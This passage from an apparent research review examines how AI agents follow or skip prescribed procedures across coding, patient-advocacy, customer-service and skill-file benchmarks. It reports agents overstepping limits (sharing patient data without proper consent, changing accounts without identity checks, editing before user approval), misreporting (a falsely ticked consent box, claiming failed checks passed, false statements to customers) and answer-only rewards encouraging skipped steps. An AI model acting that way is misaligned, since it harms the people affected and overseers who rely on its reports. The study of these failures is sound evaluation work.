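| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 56.3% |
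| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 39.4% |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 64.8% |

Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase in order. It lost points mainly because it also ran the project's existing tests. The plan did not mention this step, but it can help an agent check its patch. GPT-5 mini ran existing tests too, but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models also tended to skip reproduction, and when they did reproduce the bug, it was often before navigating. DeepSeek-V3 almost never went outside the plan.

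The most compliant model also resolved the most issues, but GPT-5 mini resolved far more than DeepSeek-V3 with a lower compliance score. Within each model, the compliance scores of successful and failed attempts differ by at most 0.04. Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps all four models, but these scores provide little support for that. Their experiments with the plan removed provide better evidence.

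### Removing the plan

Without a plan, the agents received only the issue and a request to change the code to meet the requirements. Each model still showed a characteristic pattern. Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases in the usual order, with other actions in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence and often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

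Without the plan, all four models resolved fewer issues. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose usual approach resembled the plan, and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. So the plan helped most when a model would otherwise have done less, even though the DeepSeek models had only partly followed it.

Small differences in success mean little in this study, because the same model with the same plan often gets different results. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and counted the issues that each model resolved either every time or never. There were 401 for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. The outcome varied between runs for the remaining issues, which made up about a fifth to two fifths of the total, depending on the model.

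### Dropping, adding and reordering phases

The next table gives the compliance score for each version of the plan, measured against that version. The pairs again show successful attempts first.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
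| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| With existing tests run at the start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| With a summary of changes at the end | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

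Removing the reproduction phase from the plan lowered every model's success rate. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced bugs in some attempts, but less consistently than when they had no plan. They also resolved noticeably fewer issues, whereas removing the whole plan had reduced that number only slightly. Apparently they followed the shorter plan closely enough to skip some of the bug reproduction that had been helping them.

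Removing the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch and correct faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan, got only slightly worse. Devstral-small's performance fell less than it had when the reproduction phase was removed. Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan.

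The effect of an added phase depended on the phase and the model. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran existing tests, so a plan that required this hardly changed their success. DeepSeek-V3's success fell further, and it covered less than 60% of the longer plan. The researchers suggest that lengthy test output early in the attempt distracted it from finding and fixing the bug. Asking for a summary at the end made almost no difference to these three models' success because the patch was already finished by then.

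When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still followed the standard order. Its successful attempts covered 99% of the phases but scored 0.75 for order, the score for carrying out all four phases in the standard order. Success rates fell moderately for both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigating to patching, as the new plan required, and resolved 196 issues, up from 191. On the issues with stable results, its success rate was nearly the same under both plans, 38.3% and 38%.

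DeepSeek-R1 did badly under every altered plan, but its results are weak evidence about the effects of plans. In 349 attempts under the plan without reproduction and 413 under the plan with a closing summary, it wrote its tool calls as plain text that SWE-agent could not execute, and the attempts ended after repeated errors. A request for a closing summary should not make it harder to call a tool. Compliance in its failed attempts dropped from 0.72 to 0.42 even when the researchers repeated the standard plan. Either this model is sensitive to almost any change in its prompt, or something else about those runs was different.

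### Repeating the plan during the task

An agent's context fills up with file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning, so the plan at the beginning may lose influence. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the standard plan every five steps. They report that the reminders reduced violations and improved success, including on the issues with stable results.

The effect on compliance scores was smaller than that summary suggests. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.02, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small barely changed. Devstral-small had little room to improve, but GPT-5 mini had more and still covered no more of the plan than before. If it had been skipping the reproduction phase because it lost track of the instruction, a reminder every five steps should have helped.

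Other developers have built more selective reminders. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that repeating all the instructions every few turns wastes tokens on instructions the agent does not currently need. Its agent, OpenDev, receives a short message just before a decision where it is likely to make a mistake, such as ending a task too early. The message appears to come from the user because another system message tends to have little effect after 40 turns.

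*Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second agent that, every few steps, updates a record of the task and decides whether the working agent needs a reminder. This avoids repeating a plan that the working agent is already following, but it depends on the second agent noticing when the working agent is about to miss a step.

### A harder set of issues

Models may have seen SWE-bench Verified issues, or successful attempts to fix them, during training. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and was designed to overlap less with training data. The models resolved so few of its 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan.

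Compliance was 13% lower on average across models and plan settings. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead of new ones. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort alternating between navigating and patching, often without reaching validation.

This drop could mean that the models had memorised how to work through the easier benchmark, or that harder issues left agents too little opportunity to finish. The two benchmarks differ in both respects, so the drop fits either explanation equally well. Thirty-one issues are also too few for firm conclusions about individual models. The researchers chose issues that some model had resolved with the standard plan, which favours that plan in any comparison of success rates.

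### Whether training builds in a workflow

Liu and colleagues infer that each model learned its own workflow in training and follows it when the plan is missing or unfamiliar. They call for fine-tuning that teaches models to follow whatever plan they receive, instead of teaching them plans for particular tasks.

Devstral-small provides the best evidence for this view. It went through the standard phases without being told to, kept reproducing bugs when the plan omitted that phase, and kept the standard order when the plan changed it. Other models also continued to carry out phases outside the plan. Under the plan without validation, DeepSeek-V3's score for extra phases fell from 0.99 to about 0.85, roughly what it would score if it added one extra phase in half or more of its attempts. Its difficulty with running existing tests also supports this view, since it did not normally run them.

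Some of this persistence has simpler explanations. An agent must find the right file before it can edit it, so navigating first doesn't show that it learned a workflow. An agent that has just written a failing test has an obvious reason to run it again after the patch, even if the plan no longer mentions validation. The researchers also describe these phases as removed from the plan rather than forbidden, so carrying one out lowers the compliance score but doesn't necessarily break an instruction.

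The models also changed their behavior in response to the plan, which they would not do if they were only following a fixed workflow. The DeepSeek models did more with the standard plan than without one, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced fewer bugs when the plan omitted reproduction. In its successful attempts, Devstral-small covered 99% of the five-phase plan, so it almost always wrote the summary.

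A direct request can override a strong habit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied newer models on the same 500 issues. The usual prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the method to the model. GPT-5.2 created a new test file for only 2.4% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so for 97.6%. When the prompt required at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 wrote one for 478 of the 500 issues. Kimi K2 Thinking was harder to redirect, and still wrote new test files for 151 issues when told not to write any. This is better evidence of a persistent habit than a model carrying out a phase that was removed from its plan, because here the prompt prohibited new test files.

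Even if these habits are real, neither study shows that fine-tuning created them. Liu and colleagues did not test any model before and after a round of training. Their four models differ in size, developer, training data and whether they reason at length, and any of these could affect how they work. Devstral-small's attempts averaged 86 distinct actions, compared with 14 or 15 for the DeepSeek models, which gave it many more opportunities to cover every phase, but the correlation between compliance and the size of an attempt was very weak. The workflow could also come from pretraining, since developers have long described debugging in these terms. Giving a model an unfamiliar plan before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

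### When skipping a phase is sensible

An agent that skips reproduction may be ignoring the plan, or it may have judged that a simple bug doesn't need a test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strict compliance does not always help. In their experiments, without a plan, each model resolved 11 to 34 issues that it had not resolved with the standard plan. Much of this was chance, and only 4 to 16 issues per model remained when the researchers restricted the comparison to issues with stable results.

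The researchers read these attempts and found a common pattern. With the plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly patched the code and failed. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Skipping the test could be good judgement, since the model does that step poorly. The model may also have remembered the fix from its training data, in which case skipping the test would work much less well on a new bug.

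Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that agents can often patch an issue successfully without writing a new test file. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 issues both under the usual prompt and when told to write tests, though 27 issues went from failure to success and 27 went the other way. The tests increased its output by about 20%. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 13 fewer issues with 49% fewer input tokens, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner resolved 9 fewer with 33% fewer.

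None of these differences in success was statistically significant, but a real loss of several percentage points is still possible. The researchers ran each prompt only once per issue. An agent that added no test files may still have tested its patch by running existing tests or checking the code with a single command.

GPT-5 mini shows some sign of adjusting its work to the difficulty of the issue. On easy issues, its successful attempts covered 72% of the standard plan and its failed attempts 82%, so skipping parts of the plan did no visible harm. On hard issues, successful attempts covered 85% and failed attempts 62%. The researchers found that it included the reproduction phase more often on harder problems, as one would expect if it skips the phase when it seems unnecessary. The low coverage in failed hard attempts is less informative, because an agent that never finds a workable patch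 may also never reach validation.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) allows for sensible omissions in plans that agents write themselves by scoring only the steps that are still needed. That is reasonable when an agent learns that part of its own plan is redundant. But a user who prescribes a reproduction test may want more than a correct patch, perhaps a test to keep in the project so that the bug does not return. In that case, a skipped step is still an omission, as with the identity check before a refund, even if the agent was right that the task could succeed without it.

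## Agents that complete the task but skip required steps

Some required steps in healthcare administration and customer service protect people, but an agent can often finish the job without them. For example, an agent may get a patient a wheelchair without ever asking for the patient's consent. A test that checks only the result counts this as a success, so several research teams have scored the result and the procedure separately. They used off-the-shelf models without further training.

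### Patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates the work of patient advocates, who deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf. Its 47 cases are based on real ones, with fictional names and details. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts. It has 150 actions to find out, for instance, which insurer pays for a walker and who can prescribe it.

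A program stores the facts of each case and checks every action when the agent takes it. To pass, a run must reach every required outcome without breaking a rule. The agent needs permission for protected actions, such as the patient's consent before it sends records to a clinic. It must also confirm each fact with a source before using it, and avoid actions the case prohibits.

Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). This share was 11% in light cases, 24% in standard cases and 45% in hard ones. Part of this increase comes from the difficulty rating, which counts the permissions an agent has to obtain, so an agent has more chances to miss one in a hard case.

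The table covers the eight models that completed more than half of their runs.

| Model | Reached every outcome | Also kept the rules | Share of completed runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.6% | 32.6% | 40% |
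| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 52.5% | 44.0% | 16% |

Claude Opus 5 completed far more cases than any other model, but it passed no more often than Grok 4.6. With only 47 cases, the differences in pass rate among the top six models are not statistically significant.

Missing permissions were the most common fault, affecting 164 of the 254 runs. An action or message without evidence appeared in 126 runs, and a prohibited action appeared in 88. Some runs had more than one fault. Across all 1,974 runs, 82% of the permission breaches concerned the patient's consent.

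In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Sixteen runs achieved every outcome, but none followed the rules. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 asked for consent, and the patient allowed it to contact the primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. It then ticked a box on the form confirming that the patient had reviewed when the authorisation would end and how to revoke it, although it had never discussed this with the patient. Later it booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent for the primary care office.

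Completed runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that followed the rules, so the agents don't seem to have been taking shortcuts. Harder cases explain some of that difference, but when the same model completed the same case both ways, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average.

A model that missed a permission in one attempt at a case usually missed one again in another attempt. In seven hard cases, 52 runs reached every outcome but none passed, almost always because of a single permission that nearly every agent missed. Since so many different models missed the same step, the cases may not have made the need for it clear. The agents did not receive a list of the permission rules, but they could open a general guide to consent and did so in 76% of runs. Permission breaches occurred in 29% of the runs in which the agent had read the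 guide, compared with 39% of the others. So in some of these failures the agent ignored a written rule, while in others it did not recognise that a rule applied.

In a further experiment that supports this reading, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route through each case that the researchers had already verified as safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%. The route also told the agents whom to contact, so it removed the need to search as well as any doubt about permissions. Still, both models rarely skipped a step when given the whole sequence.

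Reducing the amount of reasoning had the opposite effect and affected the procedure more than the result. With minimal reasoning, the rate at which Muse Spark reached every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, while its pass rate fell by 27 points.

The true rate of rule-breaking could be higher than these figures, because the program does not score another 134 rules that require judgement about the conversation. It could also be lower, because the language model that translated the agents' requests into actions the program could check may have made errors. The researchers did not measure its accuracy on these runs. They also have no human baseline, so it is unclear how often a professional advocate would pass.

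### Customer-service successes, checked again

Two other teams reanalyzed conversations from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. Both benchmarks score the agent mainly on the final state of the company's database.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, used a tool called AgentPex to examine 424 conversations. AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and judge whether the agent followed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score in 58 of the conversations, but AgentPex found that it broke at least one rule in 48 of those (83%).

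However, that percentage is a poor measure of skipped steps, because most of the faults the researchers counted did not involve leaving out a step. The instructions explicitly told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 conversations, which accounted for 449 of the 723 faults.

The missing calculator calls are a clearer example of an omission. The instructions required the agent to use a calculator tool, but in 11 instances Claude did the arithmetic in its reply, for example "$248 + $259 = $507". The sum is correct, so the database can end up correct too, and the benchmark's score does not reflect the omission. AgentPex can detect it because it turns the requirement into a rule and checks the log for the corresponding call.

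Other omissions were more serious. In seven cases, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. Neither of the other models did this, although all three scored similarly on the benchmark.

Some of the omissions AgentPex reports are debatable. In one conversation, a customer asked Claude to cancel two of their seven flight bookings because they clashed with others. Claude cancelled them but did not look them up again to confirm, which AgentPex marked as a skipped step. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted from the customer's request. Checking again is sensible, but it was not a required step if nobody prescribed it.

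The rule extraction and the judging both rely on a language model, GPT-5 mini. Human reviewers checked 13 of the violations it reported and agreed with all of them, but this sample covered only one type of rule in one of the three industries.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a different set of checks. GPT-5 reads the company's policy and the whole transcript, then judges whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about the policy and the customer's data were true, and whether it did what it said it had done. It also checks whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. An attempt that completed the task but fails any of these checks no longer counts as a success. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the checks.

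| Model | Retail, before | Retail, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Depending on the model and industry, 27 to 78% of the successes failed at least one check. Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes". They read all 131 such cases from the airline conversations and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them.

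Many of these failures were false statements rather than skipped steps. In the airline cases, 24 to 35% of the errors were policy violations in the agent's actions, which include forbidden actions as well as missing checks. Another 2 to 19% were mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, as when a customer agreed to a transfer that the agent never made. Most of the rest were wrong statements about prices, flights or rules. In one example, GPT-5 looked up a customer whose record listed a regular membership, then told a human employee that she was a Gold member.

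Under these checks, the missing calculator call would count as a policy breach if the judge noticed it. A wrong sum would be easier to catch because it would also make the agent's statement false. For instance, Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the data it had retrieved implied $542.

A few of the corrupt successes were caused by the simulation. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. In one case, GPT-5 correctly refused a cancellation and offered a new booking, which the customer accepted while ending the conversation. The benchmark expected an unchanged database, so the attempt counted as a success only because the booking was never made.

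### Catching a correct guess

Both of these methods use a language model to decide whether a step is missing. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, uses a program instead. The agent reads the rules in ordinary language, and the program applies the same rules, written as code, to the same tools and data. The benchmark's 663 tasks cover a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market.

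Suppose a customer wants to book a driving test, and the rules require the agent to verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. When the agent makes the booking, the program checks whether the customer's details satisfy both conditions. It then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would produce. If the customer is eligible, an agent that books the driving test without looking anything up passes both checks.

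The third check catches this lucky guess. The benchmark includes a graph of which actions must come before which others, and the program compares the agent's log with this graph. If the agent made the booking without the required lookups, the attempt fails. The check would also catch a missing calculator call if the rules required the calculation before, say, charging the customer.

Under the rules, an action may depend on a single condition, all of several conditions, any one of several conditions, or a chain of conditions that the agent has to verify in order. The researchers varied which conditions a customer met, so an agent that always agreed or always refused would fail many tasks.

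The published results are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and six other models passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it attempted. These percentages don't measure how often agents skip steps, because an agent also fails if it does every check and then makes the wrong decision.

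A log of tool calls is enough to apply this method, but only to rules that a programmer can write as code.

### Skipped and merged steps in coding sessions

Many instructions in a coding session are about when to stop and ask. A developer may want the agent to propose a change, wait for approval and only then edit the file. If the agent proposes and makes the edit in one step, the developer has no chance to approve it first, even if the code is good.

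In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) built 16 coding scenarios from interviews with programmers and summaries of real usage. These scenarios include a simulated user who responds during the session, unlike the fixed plans for software repair. Each agent works through every scenario twice, once with a neutral user and once with an irritable one. GPT-5.4 then reviews each session and scores the end result separately from how well the agent followed the user's rules, steps and order.

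The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 across 15 systems, so agents that produced better results generally followed instructions better too. The written reviews are more useful than the scores for finding omissions. The review of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lists "skipped or merged steps", edits and tests done before the user had approved them, and cases where the model reported that all checks had passed when some had failed.

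DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash had nearly the same overall score, but Pro was significantly better at following instructions, especially at keeping steps separate and pausing when required. Flash ignored these requirements more often and finished more of the work within its time limit, with an end-result score of 73, compared with 66 for Pro. Skipping the pauses may have helped Flash finish, but it also generated text more than twice as fast, which would have helped anyway. In the patient-advocacy cases, by contrast, breaking a rule did not save any steps.

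The reviews and the scores do not always match. According to the researchers, GPT-5.5 was often better than Claude Opus 4.7 at keeping steps separate and waiting for confirmation, while Opus was better at preserving the purpose of the task. Opus still scored higher on following instructions, 75 to 70. That score covers every explicit rule, so an agent can score well even if it combines steps that should be separate.

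The judge may also be unreliable. Podivilov and colleagues have not yet formally compared it with human reviewers. When they had two models judge the same pairs of sessions, the judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of these disagreements each chose the agent from its own developer. Half of this bias was in the judges' assessments of how pleasant the agents seemed, and little of it was in their assessments of how well the agents followed instructions.

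### Finding a skill file and obeying it

Companies that use agents for recurring work often write the procedure down once, in a skill file. The file describes when the procedure applies, which steps to take and what to avoid. At first, the agent usually sees only the file's name and a short description, which saves space, and it has to open the file to read the steps. It can therefore skip the whole procedure without reading it.

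Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured finding and obeying separately, using 79 real skill files and 177 tasks. "Trigger" records whether the agent opened the right file. "Compliance" is the weighted share of prescribed requirements that it met, and "Boundary" is the same for prohibitions. The overall score is

score = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

Trigger is 1 or 0 for each attempt. An agent that opens the file, meets 60% of the requirements and respects every prohibition scores 0.72. If it never opens the file, it scores 0 whatever else it does.

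The researchers tested eight models in two harnesses, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best average score, 0.613. In Claude Code, the models opened the right file in 32 to 97% of attempts, but once they had opened it, all eight met between 58 and 64% of the requirements. GLM-5.1 opened the right file least often, yet it then complied as well as any other model.

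These compliance rates are probably lower than they would be for whole skill files. The researchers removed every requirement that a strong model would meet without reading the file, so the benchmark covers only steps that depart from common practice. Compliance also depended on the harness. After GPT-5.5 opened the file, its compliance rate was 63% in Claude Code and 49% in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

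Putting the full text of the file in the agents' instructions from the start led more agents to use the procedure, but those that would have opened the file anyway followed it about as well as before.

Following only part of a procedure can be worse than ignoring it. Han and colleagues compared 779 attempts that used skill files with attempts by the same models at the same tasks without them. Task completion was higher with the files when the agent's compliance score was above about 0.5, and lower when the score was below that. An agent may, for example, start using a prescribed format but not finish. The comparison doesn't prove that poor compliance caused the losses, because an attempt that went wrong for another reason could score badly on both compliance and task completion.

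Some steps are easy to miss because they come after the visible work is done. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill file for clinical notes that requires the agent to delete the notes and session files after processing them. In the test, the agent finished the requested work but left a note and a summary on the disk. A program found the omission by checking for the files.

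The 86 cases in this benchmark test how agents handle relations between instructions, such as a condition that must hold first or a fallback if something fails. Agents produced the unsafe result in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers selected relations whose violation would cause serious harm and worded some requests to apply mild pressure, such as "handle it end-to-end", so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Giving the agent a checklist of the relations to consult before and after working reduced violations by 63% on the cases it targeted.

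### Letting a program run the procedure

An agent given a checklist still has to decide to do each step. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) took that decision away from the agent. A language model reads the skill file once and extracts the required steps, their order, conditions and prohibitions. The system then turns these into a program, which runs the procedure and calls a model only for steps that require interpretation.

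The researchers tested 11 skill files for work such as privacy compliance and clinical reports, where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly. Agents that read the file themselves satisfied between 26.2 and 54.0% of the requirements on average, depending on the model. They received the file directly, so the missed requirements were not due to failing to find it. When Claude Opus 5 had converted the files into programs, all four models scored 100%, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With programs written by two other models, scores were between 96.4 and 100%.

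Better wording achieved much less. An automatic method that repeatedly revised the instructions raised GPT-4o's adherence from 32.6 to 37.2%.

If an agent took two steps in the wrong order, every requirement attached to that order counted as failed, so the low scores for reading the file do not mean that agents left out half or more of the steps. The 100% is also an indirect measurement, because GPT-5 judged each requirement from the record of the run and the structure of the program. That structure may have made it easier to give the programs credit. Still, a gap of 46 points or more is too large to attribute to scoring alone, particularly since the researchers saw Llama stop before the end of the procedure when it worked from the file.

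One of the skill files covers protected health information, which US law allows a healthcare provider to share with an outside company only under certain conditions. The file requires the agent to check that a suitable agreement with the company is in place before sending the information. A program can run this check every time it reaches that step and make sending impossible unless the agreement is valid. Merely blocking forbidden calls at run time would prevent an improper transmission, but it would not make an agent carry out a step it had forgotten.

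The program still relies on the model to detect whether a document contains protected health information. If the model misses it, the program follows the branch for harmless documents and never runs the check. The information then goes to a company that should not have it, even though the program followed its instructions exactly.

In the programs that Opus wrote, 83.7% of the requirements were built into the structure, and the other 16.3% were still written instructions that a model could ignore. For some of the built-in requirements, the structure guarantees only that the program will call a model at the right point, not that the model's answer will be right. The conversion also depends on how a model reads the file. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.5% of the requirements when it wrote the programs, so those programs could not enforce them.

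The same limit applies to the consent form in the scooter case. A program could easily have refused to submit the form until the agent ticked the box about revoking consent, but Claude Opus 5 did tick it. To prevent the false statement, the program would have needed a record of what the patient had confirmed, which the simulation had and an ordinary form does not.

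## Training a tool-using model on a compliance score

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tried to train the model itself to follow a procedure instead of having a program run it. They wrote the steps as logical rules, scored an agent's tool calls against those rules, and used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike the agent studies described so far, theirs measures adherence before and after training.

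### From a rule to a formula

AgentLTL treats a trajectory as a numbered list of tool calls, each with the tool's name, its arguments and its result. The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The rule that a citation must follow every search becomes

G(search → F cite)

G ("globally") means something holds at every point in the trajectory. F ("finally") means something holds now or at some later point. The arrow means "if, then". The formula therefore requires every search call to be followed later by a citation.

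A program checks call by call whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, which requires a citation at some point after every search. The trajectory "search, read, cite" satisfies it. Adding another search at the end breaks it, because no citation follows that search. The trajectory "search, search, cite" also satisfies it, since the one citation comes after both searches. A user who wanted a separate citation for each search would need a stricter rule. A trajectory with no searches passes too, so a procedure that requires a search needs an additional rule.

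Rules can also apply to every item in a set of data. Suppose a tool returns the numbers 8, 2 and 46, and a rule requires the agent to call a second tool with each one. The program turns this rule into three checks, so it detects if the agent skips 46.

### The score and its six layers

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all the rules)

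If a procedure has four rules with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the agent breaks a rule with weight 2, its score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The scoring doesn't use a language model, so the same trajectory always gets the same score.

The rules come in six layers, and the designers chose the weights.

| Layer | What its rules require | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 |
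| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Calls use the values given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3. Full sequence | All required calls appear in the right order | 4 |
| 4. Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| 5. Counts | The agent calls a tool the required number of times, or never | 3 |
| 6. Exact arguments | Calls use the right values, including those computed from earlier results | 1 |

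Omitting one call can break rules in several layers, because the sequence is incomplete, the count is too low and any pair that includes the call fails. A wrong number carried over from an earlier mistake mostly affects layer 6, which has the lowest weight. Layers 3 to 5 make up about 73% of the total weight, so the score penalises omissions and wrong order much more than arithmetic errors.

Elkoussy and Perez first tested seven untuned models, with 26 billion to a trillion parameters, on a benchmark with 12 kinds of procedure, called templates. The procedures are built from eight arithmetic tools with uninformative names such as "tool_a" and require 2 to 50 tool calls. In one template, the model gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results.

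Every model did worst on layer 3, which checks the full sequence of calls. The models satisfied from 11.1% (Gemma-4-26B) to 68.6% (Qwen3-Next-80B) of these rules, compared with 86 to 98% of the rules about counts. Layer 3 is also the strictest layer, since one misplaced call breaks the rule. Still, the high scores for counts suggest that the models usually made the required calls but in the wrong order.

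DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest case of a model answering correctly without following the required order. It gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs and satisfied 95.0% of the count rules, but only 15.3% of the sequence rules. The researchers attribute some of these failures to models making several calls at once when the procedure required one after another, which is closer to merging steps than to skipping them.

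### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The training used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. The model makes a group of attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and the training program calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

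Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative advantage. It also limits how much the model can change in one update and usually penalises it for moving too far from the starting model.

Suppose a model makes four attempts that all reach the right answer, but two of them skip a required check. If the reward depends only on the answer, all four get a reward of 1. Each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't penalize skipping the check. If the group also includes failed attempts, the four correct attempts get the same positive advantage, so training reinforces the two that skipped the check as much as the two that completed it.

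Elkoussy and Perez used a reward with three parts:

reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness

The answer part is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Closeness is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the agent's calls and a reference trajectory. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1 to d, and each call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. Closeness is therefore 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 for one missing call.

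If the skipped check was one call and lowered compliance to 0.75, the two incomplete attempts earn 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.09, or about 0.72, while the complete ones earn 1. The incomplete attempts get an advantage of −1 and the complete ones +1, so training favours the complete attempts. A smaller gap in rewards would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. With these weights, an attempt that made every call correctly but reported the wrong number would earn about 0.78, more than one that skipped the check but reported the right number.

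Other experiments show that this problem with answer-only rewards occurs in practice. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its maths answers were right. Some of its solutions jumped to the correct result with no valid derivation. When the model had to answer these problems without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 likeliest replies 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where its solutions were correct but flawed in other ways. The model could often reach the answer without a derivation, and the reward didn't require one. Scoring the whole solution against criteria written for each problem reduced these jumps by 71%.

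The evidence from agents is less clear. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, used GRPO to train a model to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. The model never searched successfully when it was rewarded only for its final output, but always did when it was also rewarded for the search. However, the model rewarded only for its output also got no answers exactly right, so its training had collapsed and it hadn't learned a useful shortcut. In a second experiment with another algorithm, an agent rewarded only for answers got 43.2% right on average, close to the 44.7% for an agent rewarded at every turn. Rewarding only the answer evidently doesn't always make a model skip steps, but it doesn't discourage skipping a step when the model can answer correctly without it.

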